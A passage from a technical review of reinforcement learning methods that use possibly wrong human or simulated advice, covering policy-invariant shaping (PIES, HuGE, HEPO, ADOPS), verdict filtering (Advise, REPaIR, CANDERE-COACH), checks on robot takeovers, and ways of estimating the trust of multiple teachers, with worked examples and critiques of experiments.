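- Lazy PIES picks each option half the time until the advice has the lower average return, and then drops the advice for good.
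- Racing PIES also alternates at random, but drops the advice only when its most optimistic estimate is below the most pessimistic estimate for the task policy.
- UCB-PIES always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate.

The last two predict future returns with a small neural network whose weights cannot be negative. The predicted learning curve for the task policy can therefore only rise or stay level, even after a few bad episodes.

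They tested the methods in a 400-cell grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Good advice rewarded steps towards the goal, adversarial advice rewarded steps away from it, and "friendly but sub-optimal" advice led to a nearer exit worth only 5. With the friendly advice, a standard bandit method kept going to the nearer exit. UCB-PIES found the optimal policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and Racing PIES took longer. Adversarial advice slightly hindered both, while Lazy PIES stopped using it immediately. All three benefited from good advice.

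The friendly advice resembles the top-row rule, which is the harder case for Lazy PIES. In the earlier example, the average return without the rule overtakes the average with it after about 490 episodes. If each option learned only from its own episodes, Lazy PIES would need about 980 episodes to drop the rule. But the task policy also learns from the episodes that follow the advice, so Lazy PIES would probably drop the rule sooner.

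This sharing violates an assumption in the theory behind the other two methods, that the return from one option doesn't depend on how often the agent has used the other. Advice can speed up the task policy only if that assumption is false. Racing PIES also treats successive predictions as independent, although the networks behind them learn from largely the same data, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. The agent still ends up with the optimal policy if it drops the advice, because no version discards the task policy. The bandit methods also sped up learning in cart-pole and the video game Pong, where the advice came from agents that had already learned the task. As in the 2020 experiments, no people gave advice.

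### Comparisons that choose only where to explore

Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) separates human input from the policy more completely, and its developers tested it with a crowd. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) observe that a reward both defines the right behaviour and leads the agent towards it. HuGE uses human input only to lead the agent.

A person sees two states the agent has reached and says which is closer to the goal. From many such answers, the program learns an estimated distance d(s) for every state s. It then picks a state b to explore from, with probability

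p(b) = exp(−α d(b)) / Σ exp(−α d(s))

where the sum runs over all the states reached so far, and α sets how far the program trusts its estimates. If there are only two states, with estimated distances of 1 and 3, and α is 1, the program picks the nearer one 88% of the time. With α at zero, it picks each half the time.

The agent travels to the chosen state, acts at random for a while and stores what happened. It then relabels each path with the state it actually reached. If the grid-world agent sets out for the goal but ends up in the top-right corner, its path is still a correct example of how to reach that corner. The policy takes the desired destination as an input and learns to imitate such examples, so a person's wrong answer can send the agent to a useless place without teaching it a false route.

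The largest human experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. The 109 volunteers lived in 13 countries and gave 2,678 answers, about 25 each. They could press "I don't know" instead of choosing. The agent learned the task, and did better with their answers than with 1,670 answers from four people or with those of a program that compared states by a simple distance formula. Torne and colleagues infer that a wider variety of feedback does no harm, which seems fair. But the larger crowd also gave 60% more answers, so the experiment can't show that variety helped.

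These volunteers weren't robotics experts, but they knew what success looked like because the instructions listed the three steps and included a video of the arm completing them. They were also acquaintances of the research team, and nearly three quarters had a college or graduate degree. The result therefore doesn't show how well HuGE would work with people who misunderstand the task.

The comparison with other methods covered six tasks and used the program's answers. The table shows the remaining distance to the goal after training, averaged over four runs, with a separate scale for each task.

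| Task | HuGE | Comparisons turned into a reward | Relabelling without human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck round walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.72 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.87 |

HuGE came closest in every row. However, the agent in the middle column also used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating exploration from learning. The separation is also unnecessary when the reward is good enough. In the maze, an agent that received the program's distance formula directly as a reward finished at 0.0, slightly better than HuGE.

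Torne and colleagues then added random errors to the distances used to generate the answers in the four-room task. More noise slowed learning, but the agent still reached the goal. In one run, the estimates had three "nearest" points, counting both true and false ones. HuGE explored around all of them, whereas an agent maximising the estimates as a reward could have settled at a false one.

A shared false belief would be harder to overcome than random noise. Every state can still be selected, but the chance can be tiny. If people's answers make a dead end look 10 units closer than the right doorway and α is 1, the program picks the dead end about 22,000 times as often. HuGE also guarantees less than PIES in one respect, because it counts an attempt as successful if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends. The detour along the top row would therefore be as good as the shortest route.

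### What the guarantee leaves out

Policy invariance means that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent may reach that policy only after unlimited training. Invariance does not limit how much the shaping reward slows learning before then, and the slowdown can be severe.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) argue in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that designers should aim for improvement instead. They asked twelve graduate students with varying experience of machine learning and robotics to write shaping rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train an agent, watch it and revise their formula, but two still got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

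On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the result of the benchmark's carefully designed reward, agents that maximised only the students' rewards scored 0.44, while agents with potential-based shaping scored 0.00. In a separate test on 29 benchmark tasks with carefully designed rewards, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice. That conclusion is too strong, because the guarantee is about the optimum and poor performance after limited training doesn't contradict it. Their version also used each student's reward formula as the potential, and a formula for judging single moments may be a poor estimate of a state's long-term value. Still, the results show that an agent trained with an invariant method can learn nothing.

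Their own method, HEPO, scored 0.94. It trains two policies at the same time. The first maximises the written reward alone. The second maximises the sum of the written reward and the task reward, under the constraint that it earns at least as much task reward as the first. Whenever it earns less, the program gives the task reward more weight. HEPO does not guarantee an optimal policy, and its constraint is weakest when the written reward is worst. If the first policy earns no task reward, the second can satisfy the constraint without earning any. Comparing the second policy with one trained only on the task reward would avoid this, but it worked less well in their tests.

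Long tasks with rare rewards are also difficult for invariant methods. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely scores by chance. The extra reward was an automatic bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so this was not a test of human advice. Neither PIES nor the potential-based methods beat an agent that received the bonus directly.

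One of those methods gives the agent bonuses throughout the episode, then subtracts them all at the end. To cancel the bonuses exactly, the subtraction must account for discounting. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end requires a final penalty of about 37,600, which may be one reason such methods struggle in long episodes.

ADOPS, Forbes and colleagues' method, adjusts a bonus only where the bonus would change which action is best. In the cell above the start, going up is worth 0.11 less than going right. ADOPS leaves alone a bonus that adds 0.05 to the value of going up, but shrinks one that adds 1 until going up is again worth slightly less than going right. ADOPS outperformed the plain bonus in the game. However, it is guaranteed to preserve the best action only if the true values are known. A real agent has only its own estimates, which are least reliable early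 in training, when it most needs guidance.

The potential-based guarantee also depends on details of the software. Many current agents store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a changing potential is safe only if each move uses the potentials that applied when the agent left one state and arrived in the next. If a program later recalculates only one of the two, the terms no longer cancel. A designer who updates a potential as new human feedback arrives could easily make this mistake.

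None of these methods makes exploration safe. A PIES agent with an empty table will still follow advice into the lava at least once, and a physical robot that made a similar mistake could break. HuGE did learn on a real robot, starting from five demonstrations per task and using about 130 comparisons for moving socks and 150 for drawing the letter U. Its random exploration was acceptable because a dropped sock or a stray line does no damage.

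## Checking one teacher's suggestions against what happens

PIES fades out good and bad advice at the same rate. An agent can be more selective if it compares what a person suggested with what happened next. Early methods instead gave each teacher a fixed level of trust.

### A fixed level of trust

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced policy shaping with an algorithm called Advise. Suppose a person has called an action right r times and wrong w times, and each verdict is correct with probability C. These verdicts have probability C^r (1 − C)^w if the action is the best one, and (1 − C)^r C^w if it isn't. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action is best is

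C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w is the number of net approvals. With C = 0.7, two net approvals give 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. Five approvals and three disapprovals give the same result, because only the difference counts.

The agent also estimates from the task reward how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent gives the first a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6. The person then approves of the first action twice. If only one action can be best, these approvals give the first a probability of 0.845 and the second 0.155. The products are 0.4 × 0.845 = 0.338 and 0.6 × 0.155 = 0.093, so the agent now picks the first action with probability 0.78.

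Much of this change depends on the assumption that each state has a single best action. Without it, the verdicts would leave the second action at 0.5, and the agent would pick the approved action with probability 0.53. Griffith and colleagues subtracted 10 points for any equally good alternative so that the assumption would hold in their experiments.

Suppose the person was pressing keys at random. The two approvals then contain no information, and the agent should have stayed at 0.4. If its original preference was correct, it now picks the worse action 78% of the time. More random verdicts don't reliably fix this, because the tally drifts. After 100 of them on one action, Δ is typically about eight away from zero, and eight net approvals give a probability of 0.999. Each net approval multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so nine are enough to make the agent favour an action that would have a probability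 of one in a thousand based on its own experience alone. Someone who firmly believes that lava is floor would give those nine approvals much sooner than someone guessing. The agent's own evidence may eventually outweigh them, but Advise doesn't lower C when the teacher turns out to be wrong.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scaled total reward so that an agent without a teacher scores 0 and the maximum possible score is 1. With a perfect teacher who judged every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. When a perfect teacher judged only a tenth of the moves, it scored 0.21 and 0.16. With a teacher who judged every move but was right only 55% of the time, it scored −0.01 and 0.02, about the same as with no teacher. These verdicts did little harm because the agent was given the true value of C and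 gave each verdict little weight. A method that had no estimate of C, and sometimes chose actions from the verdicts alone, scored −2.87 in Pac-Man.

The researchers also gave the agent wrong values of C, the assumed probability that the teacher is right. The teacher judged half the moves and was right 80% of the time. An agent that assumed 55% learned barely faster than one without a teacher, while an agent that assumed 100% learned faster than one that assumed the correct 80%. Because the errors were random and the verdicts frequent, the majority verdict was usually right, and trusting it completely sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues warn that too high a value can lead to a poor policy, especially when verdicts are rare, and suggest estimating C during learning. The later study with 26 Pac-Man volunteers still used 0.7 for everyone.

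### A separate trust value for each move

A single value of C can't describe a teacher who is reliable in most places and always wrong in a few. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues proposed the REPaIR algorithm for such teachers in 2020. It gives each verdict on a move its own trust value, based on how well episodes containing that move have turned out. It requires a correct task reward.

For every action in every state, the program remembers the highest total reward of any episode in which the agent took that action there. It then places this best return on a scale from the lowest to the highest best return recorded for any move:

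x = (best return for this move − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trust in an approval is x, and trust in a disapproval is 1 − x. The program keeps a verdict if trust in it is at or above an upper threshold, inverts it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. The table uses best returns from −20 to 100 and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85.

| Best return for the move | x | "Good" | "Bad" |
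|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | Keep | Invert |
| 88 | 0.90 | Keep | Discard |
| 40 | 0.50 | Discard | Discard |
| −8 | 0.10 | Discard | Keep |
| −17 | 0.025 | Invert | Keep |

The program uses the best return rather than the average because a move that has been part of a very successful episode can't be catastrophic. This reasoning holds when chance plays no part, as in the task the paper simulates. When outcomes depend on chance, one lucky episode is enough to make a usually disastrous move look good permanently, because the best return never falls.

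The opposite error affects good moves that the agent has seen only in bad episodes. In the cell above the start of the grid world, the best move is right. Suppose the agent has made that move once and then stepped down into the lava, and has also reached the goal once by the top-row detour. Moving right from that cell now has the lowest best return on record, so a person's correct "good" gets a trust of 0, and the program turns it into "bad". The agent then tends to avoid the move, which delays the successful episode that would restore the person's credibility. It will recover only if it still explores enough to go right again.

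Wasted moves cause a subtler problem. In the simulated task, the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the episode. It lost 1 point per move and gained 100 for finishing correctly, so a perfect episode returned 94. An agent that added one object too many and took it out again could still return 92. A teacher would be right to criticize adding the extra object, but x for that move would be at least 0.98. At a lower threshold of 0.05, REPaIR would turn the criticism into praise.

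### What REPaIR gained

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two versions of TAMER that also use the task reward. A simulated teacher gave correct verdicts in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of states, chosen at random, and wrong ones in the rest. At each level, the researchers ran every original algorithm with ten trust settings, and the versions with REPaIR only with a setting of 0.8.

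REPaIR counted as successful at a level if it matched or beat the original algorithm for most of the ten trust settings. It succeeded at five of the six levels for each version of TAMER and at all six for policy shaping. This compares REPaIR with guessing a trust setting without knowing how reliable the teacher is. The best results came from settings that matched the teacher's true reliability.

REPaIR helped most when the teacher was right in 40% of states, beating all ten settings of policy shaping. With a teacher who was always wrong, it beat only five of the ten and lost to four, probably because policy shaping with C close to 0 already reverses every verdict correctly. With a perfect teacher, REPaIR did worse than half the settings of one version of TAMER and 60% of those of the other, perhaps because it discarded or inverted justified criticism.

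Policy shaping with REPaIR beat ordinary Q-learning only when at least 60% of states had correct verdicts, and one of the TAMER versions needed 80%. Below those levels, an agent would have done about as well or better by ignoring the teacher. The researchers also chose REPaIR's own thresholds separately for each algorithm, using 0.05 and 0.85 for one version of TAMER but 0.05 and 0.35 for policy shaping.

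In the physical experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp a cup by moving over a four-by-four grid. A camera system stood in for the human teacher, approving whenever the gripper seemed to move closer to the cup. In a quarter of the states, the gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup, which produced the kind of local error that REPaIR should catch. The area under the learning curve was 1,788 with REPaIR, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). No human teacher took part in either experiment.

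### Filtering verdicts by their consistency

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, filter verdicts without using the task reward during training. Their method checks each new verdict against a small set of verdicts known to be correct, and then passes the survivors to COACH, the algorithm that uses approval as an estimate of the advantage. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the correct verdicts, so that it predicts "good" or "bad" from a state and an action.
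2. Take a batch of new verdicts and measure how far each one departs from the prediction. If the classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.9, a "good" has a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.11 and a "bad" has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30.
3. Keep the verdicts with the lowest losses. If 30% of all verdicts are wrong, keep 70% of the batch.
4. Flip a chosen number of those with the highest losses and drop any that remain.
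5. Train both the policy and the classifier on the result.

The classifier has to keep learning because the agent reaches situations that the original correct verdicts don't cover. In cart-pole with 30% noise, 25 correct verdicts were enough to start with. The share of correct verdicts among those the filter kept rose to about 95% as the classifier continued learning, but fell over time when the classifier stayed fixed.

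With 30% of the verdicts wrong, CANDERE-COACH outperformed unfiltered COACH in cart-pole, a key-and-door maze and a simulated moon landing. At 40%, it still outperformed COACH, but its performance in cart-pole was unstable and its moon-landing score fell short of a successful landing. When the initial verdicts were noisy too, the method worked with 10% or 20% noise but began to fail at 30%.

The experiments cover the easiest kind of error. A program gave the verdicts and flipped each one with the same probability, which the agent knew. With unlimited feedback, even unfiltered COACH learned cart-pole despite 40% noise, because random errors average out. The filter let the agent learn from fewer verdicts.

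The classifier probably wouldn't catch a teacher's consistent false belief. If the teacher always approves of stepping onto a particular lava cell, and none of the initial verdicts covers that cell, the classifier can learn to predict the approval and then count it as correct. A wrong estimate of the noise would also do harm. If the noise is set at 30% but the teacher makes no mistakes, the program still removes or flips 30% of the verdicts. Li and colleagues leave situation-dependent errors and tests with people to future work.

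### Corrections from a person at the controls

When a person takes over a robot's controls, the robot can store the person's actions alongside its own. A neural network called a critic estimates the Q-value of each action, and the robot can use these estimates to judge the person's corrections.

Corrections need checking even when they come from people who know how to steer a robot. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers used Q-values from a separately trained expert agent to compare each human action with the one the robot would have taken. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of the corrections. In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Some of these corrections may have been sensible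 steps in a different plan, such as gripping the object from the other side, and the expert agent's Q-values might undervalue such steps.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, use the most direct check. For each stored state, the program compares the action in memory, which may be a human correction, with the action the robot would take now. It trains the policy to imitate

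a* = whichever of the two has the higher Q-value

If the critic values the correction at 0.6 and the robot's own action at 0.5, the robot learns to imitate the correction. If the value of its own action later rises to 0.8, it stops imitating the person in that state. This works without labels showing which actions came from a human. Restricting the choice to these two actions also keeps the robot from pursuing an untried action whose value the critic greatly overestimates.

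On a real robot that had to pick up a USB plug and insert it, this method reached 99% success after 30 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, a widely used method that learns from human corrections without this check, took about five hours to reach 100%. The speed-up can't be credited to the check alone, because the two methods also train their critics differently and the faster one plans several actions at a time. Wang and Wang list an experiment that would compare their rule with imitating every stored action, but they don't report its results.

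The check is also weakest early in training, when the robot most needs advice. The critic has little data then, so its ranking of the two actions may be mostly noise. Wang and Wang average the estimates of several critics to reduce the noise, but they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem.

### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

Human help can distort the results an agent uses to judge actions. Suppose a robot knocks a plug sideways, and a person takes over, straightens it and completes the task. The episode counts as a success, so a critic trained on the recorded returns gives some of the credit to the bad push. *ReF-HIL* identifies this weakness in Wang and Wang's method. REPaIR would have the same problem if the teacher could take control, because it judges every move by the return of the whole episode.

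One remedy is to treat a human takeover as evidence against the robot's actions just before it. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares the estimated values of the human's and the robot's actions at the takeover, and uses the difference to lower the value of the poor actions that led to it. Average success across five real tasks rose by 24.5%.

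Lowering the value of a mistake doesn't teach the critic how good the correct actions are, so ReF-HIL also uses successful human control to learn a reference policy and estimate how much reward the reference action brings. Training penalizes the robot's main critic for valuing that action below this estimate, but not for valuing it higher. The robot's actions just before a takeover must rank below the reference action.

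ReF-HIL also draws a "fence" around the actions that people have taken in similar states, and sets the value of every action outside it below that of the reference action. Human suggestions therefore limit where the robot looks for good actions. Within the fence, the robot chooses by estimated value, with no penalty for departing from what the person did.

After training on five real tasks, the robot succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of attempts. Removing the fence from the cable-routing task lowered the success rate by 18.3 percentage points. In another test on that task, the researchers kept the fence but added a penalty for departing from the reference action inside it. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded in 45% of attempts with the penalty and 90% without it, but each figure comes from a single training run.

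Like any constraint, the fence can exclude a useful action that nobody thought of. In a gear-fitting task, removing the fence raised the success rate from 95% to 100% and halved the average length of an attempt. The researchers suggest that a fence restricts more than it helps when a task needs only small adjustments, particularly if people's corrections are inconsistent.

### A bonus that the task reward can override

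Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus b for each action a person takes during a correction. Bonuses are risky, as the looping bicycle agent showed, and here the robot could learn to get into trouble to collect bonuses for the recovery. Suppose b is 0.1, a correction lasts 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot learns to repeat those steps and the bonuses spread backwards in the usual way, they can add about 1.8 to the value of the mistake that came before, while success is worth only 1.

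Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by training two critics. One learns from the task reward alone. The other, which guides the policy, has the target

task reward + b + γ × (the first critic's value for the next state)

where b is zero if the robot was in control. Each human action gets a single bonus, and none of it spreads to earlier steps. The bonus can tip the balance when two actions look about equally good, but it can't rescue an action that the task critic considers much worse.

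The bonus also shrinks as the robot tries the action itself. Suppose a human action is 0.01 worse than the robot's own, a person has taken it ten times, and b is 0.025. The bonus leads the robot to try the action, but the robot's own attempts add no bonus. After 15 of them, the average bonus for that action has fallen to 0.01, and with more attempts the robot will return to its own choice. However, Q-OIL also mildly pushes the robot to imitate human corrections, with a fixed weight, so the claim that the bonus leaves no lasting bias doesn't apply to the whole method.

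In tests with four people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL beat four established methods on both tasks. On three tasks with a real arm, it succeeded 10 to 50 percentage points more often than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also replaced the people with trained programs to vary the quality of the corrections. With perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly, and simple imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest correctors, which succeeded in only 42% to 58% of their own attempts. This suggests that checking corrections matters most when the person giving them is not very good at the task.

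### Inconsistent people and consistently wrong ones

People also disagree with themselves about when to step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. An algorithm that attributes a takeover to the last action before it will therefore often pick the wrong action.

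Their method, also called GAINS, gives the robot +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover, without trying to sort good takeovers from bad ones. The robot learns the whole range of returns that each action may bring. While exploring, it picks the action with the best average over the lower part of that range. For example, an action that returns 10 half the time and −1 half the time has a mean of 4.5 but averages only 2.1 over the lowest 70% of outcomes, so the robot prefers an action that always returns 4.

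In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time. Without this cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4%. People decided when to intervene in the simulations, but trained programs supplied the corrections, so they mainly tested inconsistent timing. The −1 also changes the task reward, so if people regularly interrupt a good manoeuvre because it looks dangerous, the robot may learn to avoid it.

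*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) limits how far the robot can depart from the average human action in each state, and loosens the limit where human actions vary widely. A multiplier for each state gives the limit more weight when the robot exceeds it and less when the robot stays within it. *BEE* also uses a separate multiplier for each state, so corrections limit the policy without requiring it to copy them.

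Variation is an imperfect sign of error, though. If a teacher makes the same wrong correction every time, there is no variation, so this rule would keep the robot close to the mistake. It would also give the robot more leeway than necessary when a teacher alternates between two good grips. A check based on task reward could in principle detect the consistent mistake, if the robot tries something else often enough to compare.

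### Ignoring guidance that fails

The check is simpler for language models when a program can mark their final answers right or wrong. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with guidance at the points where the model was most uncertain how to continue. The guidance came from a stronger model, so the study is not evidence about human suggestions.

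For each problem, the model writes some answers alone and some with guidance. A guided answer gets a training weight proportional to

max(0, its reward − the average reward of the unguided answers)

If a correct answer earns 1 and the model solves a problem alone in a quarter of its attempts, a correct guided answer gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets 0. The method also reduces the weight of guided answers as training proceeds. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it averaged 46.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also changed where the guidance appeared, so the gain can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

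Giving guidance no weight when the answer is wrong avoids one of REPaIR's mistakes. If the model makes an arithmetic slip after a good hint, it doesn't learn to avoid the hint. But a poor hint still gets credit if the model works around it and answers correctly.

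## Combining several teachers of unknown reliability

An agent can judge a single teacher only by what happens after it gets the advice, but with several teachers it can also compare them. Suppose three people each judge a move correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Three independent verdicts from one such person would give the same accuracy.

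The level of agreement also indicates how much to trust a verdict. When these three people all agree, they are right 93% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one person alone.

### When teachers share a mistake

These figures assume that the teachers make mistakes independently. If all three hold the same false beliefs, they are wrong about the same 30% of moves, and the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single teacher. They also agree about every move, so their agreement doesn't help distinguish good suggestions from bad ones.

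A partly shared misconception does almost as much damage. Suppose all the teachers are wrong about the same 20% of moves, and each is independently right about 87.5% of the rest. Each teacher is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 76.6% of the time, and adding more teachers can't raise this above 80%, whereas a majority of eleven equally accurate teachers with independent mistakes would be right 92% of the time. When all three teachers agree, they are right only 73% of the time.

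*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how strong such overlap can be. When different language models estimated unfamiliar quantities, their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.591. Averaging n answers with correlated errors is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so thirty answers were worth about 1.65. People may overlap less than language models trained on similar text. The main studies of multi-teacher learning below don't settle this, because they use simulated teachers whose mistakes are independent by design.

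### Reliability from agreement alone

A majority vote also ignores differences in skill. If three teachers are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 83.4% of the time, so the agent would do better to follow only the best teacher. It can identify that teacher without knowing any of the right answers.

A teacher's score is twice their accuracy minus one, so teachers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, the rate at which two teachers agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their scores. The program can measure this difference for each pair. It is 0.32 for the best two teachers, 0.16 for the best and the worst, and 0.08 for the remaining pair. The square of the best teacher's score is therefore 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so the score is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%.

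*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies the same idea to larger crowds who compare clips of an agent's behaviour. It computes a weight for each person from the pattern of agreement among the answers (the weights form the leading eigenvector of the answers' covariance matrix). It then counts each preference for clip A as +1 and for clip B as −1, multiplies it by the person's weight, and picks A if the sum is positive.

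In tests with 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, the weighted vote made fewer mistakes than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds. The improvement was usually less than four percentage points and was larger when people differed more in accuracy. In a crowd where the gain was about four points, the weighted vote also led to better policies for three simulated walking or running robots. In a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate, the weighted vote made little difference to the policies. Every person had to answer every question, which would be expensive with real people.

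This kind of calculation badly overestimates teachers' accuracy when they share a misconception. In the example where they are all wrong about the same 20% of moves, they agree so often that the formula estimates each one's accuracy at 90%, although it is really 70%.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a way to check whether teachers' errors are independent. With four teachers, a program can estimate accuracy from each group of three and see whether the estimates match. According to the paper, they match when errors are nearly independent and conflict when errors are strongly correlated. This could expose two teachers who copy each other. But the check misses a misconception that all four teachers share equally, because every group of three gives the same wrong estimate.

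### Updating trust while the agent learns

A task reward provides evidence from outside the group. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, use it to extend the Advise algorithm, giving each teacher a separate value of C. Suppose a teacher has approved of an action h⁺ times and disapproved h⁻ times, and the program believes with probability P that the action is the best one. The new estimate of C for that action is

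C = (P h⁺ + (1 − P) h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻)

With three approvals, one disapproval and P = 0.9, C is 0.7. If P were 0.1, the same verdicts would give 0.3. The belief P combines the verdicts with the agent's own policy, so the program repeats the calculation until C settles. It then averages C over the states the agent visits, giving more weight to states with many verdicts and Q-values far from zero, so an agent that has learned nothing hardly judges its teachers.

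The program combines the teachers by multiplying their evidence. Suppose an action starts with even odds, and teachers with C = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 all approve of it. The odds become 9 × 2.33 × 0.25 = 5.25, a probability of 0.84. Without the approval of the last teacher, who is usually wrong, the probability would have been 0.95.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, with true C values from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without teachers or one that set C to 0.8 for every teacher. In runs with one teacher, a teacher with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8. Like Advise, the method can't identify a teacher who is wrong only near the lava.

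Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, do without the task reward and judge each teacher by the group's verdict. Everyone starts with a trust of 0.5. Suppose two teachers approve of a move and one disapproves. The group's verdict is "good" with probability 2/3 and "bad" with probability 1/3, so its confidence is the difference, 1/3. The program adds 1/3 of a point to the record of successes for each approving teacher and to the record of failures for the dissenter. Trust is

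(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

which is now 0.57 for the two who agreed and 0.43 for the dissenter. As evidence accumulates, the program moves from adding up trust values to multiplying probabilities. It stores each verdict and is more likely to ask again about a move if confidence in the verdict is low.

In a test with 1,000 yes/no questions and fifty simulated teachers, each of whom answered about a tenth of the questions, this combination was more accurate than a majority vote except when all the teachers were equally reliable and less than 75% accurate. In a grid with five teachers who averaged 70% accuracy, the agent scored about 90% on a measure of closeness to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one teacher. Asking about every move took around ten times as many verdicts as asking again only when in doubt, and generally gave worse results.

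The method assumes that more than half the teachers do better than guessing. If two of the three people in the example mistake lava for floor, each correct warning from the third person lowers the trust placed in them. The third person then also has less influence in places where all three have equally good knowledge.

### Trust, ignore or reverse

TriTrust-PBRL, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, introduced, learns a reward and a trust value for each teacher at the same time. Its teachers compare two recorded behaviours, A and B. Let ΔR be the learned reward of A minus that of B, and let α_k be the trust in teacher k. The model assumes that this teacher prefers A with probability

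σ(α_k ΔR), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A is better by 2, a teacher with a trust of 1 prefers A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 chooses at random, and one with a trust of −1 prefers A 12% of the time. When a teacher's trust is negative, the program therefore treats each answer as evidence for the opposite choice.

After each answer, the program changes α_k in proportion to

(y − σ(α_k ΔR)) × ΔR

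where y is 1 if the teacher preferred A and 0 if the teacher preferred B. Take ΔR = 2 and a trust that starts near zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5. An answer that agrees with the learned reward pushes trust up by 1 unit, and an answer that disagrees pushes it down by 1 unit. A reliable teacher's trust therefore rises, and a consistently wrong teacher's trust falls below zero.

For a teacher who answers at random, the pushes cancel on average. If trust in this teacher has drifted up to 0.5, the model predicts agreement 73% of the time. An answer that agrees then adds 0.54 units, while one that disagrees subtracts 1.46, so trust moves back towards zero on average.

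A consistently wrong teacher is more useful than a random one because the program can reverse its answers and learn from them. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot with two reliable teachers, two random ones and one that was consistently wrong. After 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533, compared with 263 when a third random teacher replaced the consistently wrong one. The consistently wrong teacher was better in three of four such pairs, with an average gain of 98, but the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each result averages only five runs.

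The full method also limits trust to between −1 and 1, scales it so that the most trusted teacher's value has a magnitude of 1, and gives less weight to answers from teachers with little trust. In a separate test with the same mixture of five teachers, the robot levelled off at about 550 without this reweighting and reached about 950 with it.

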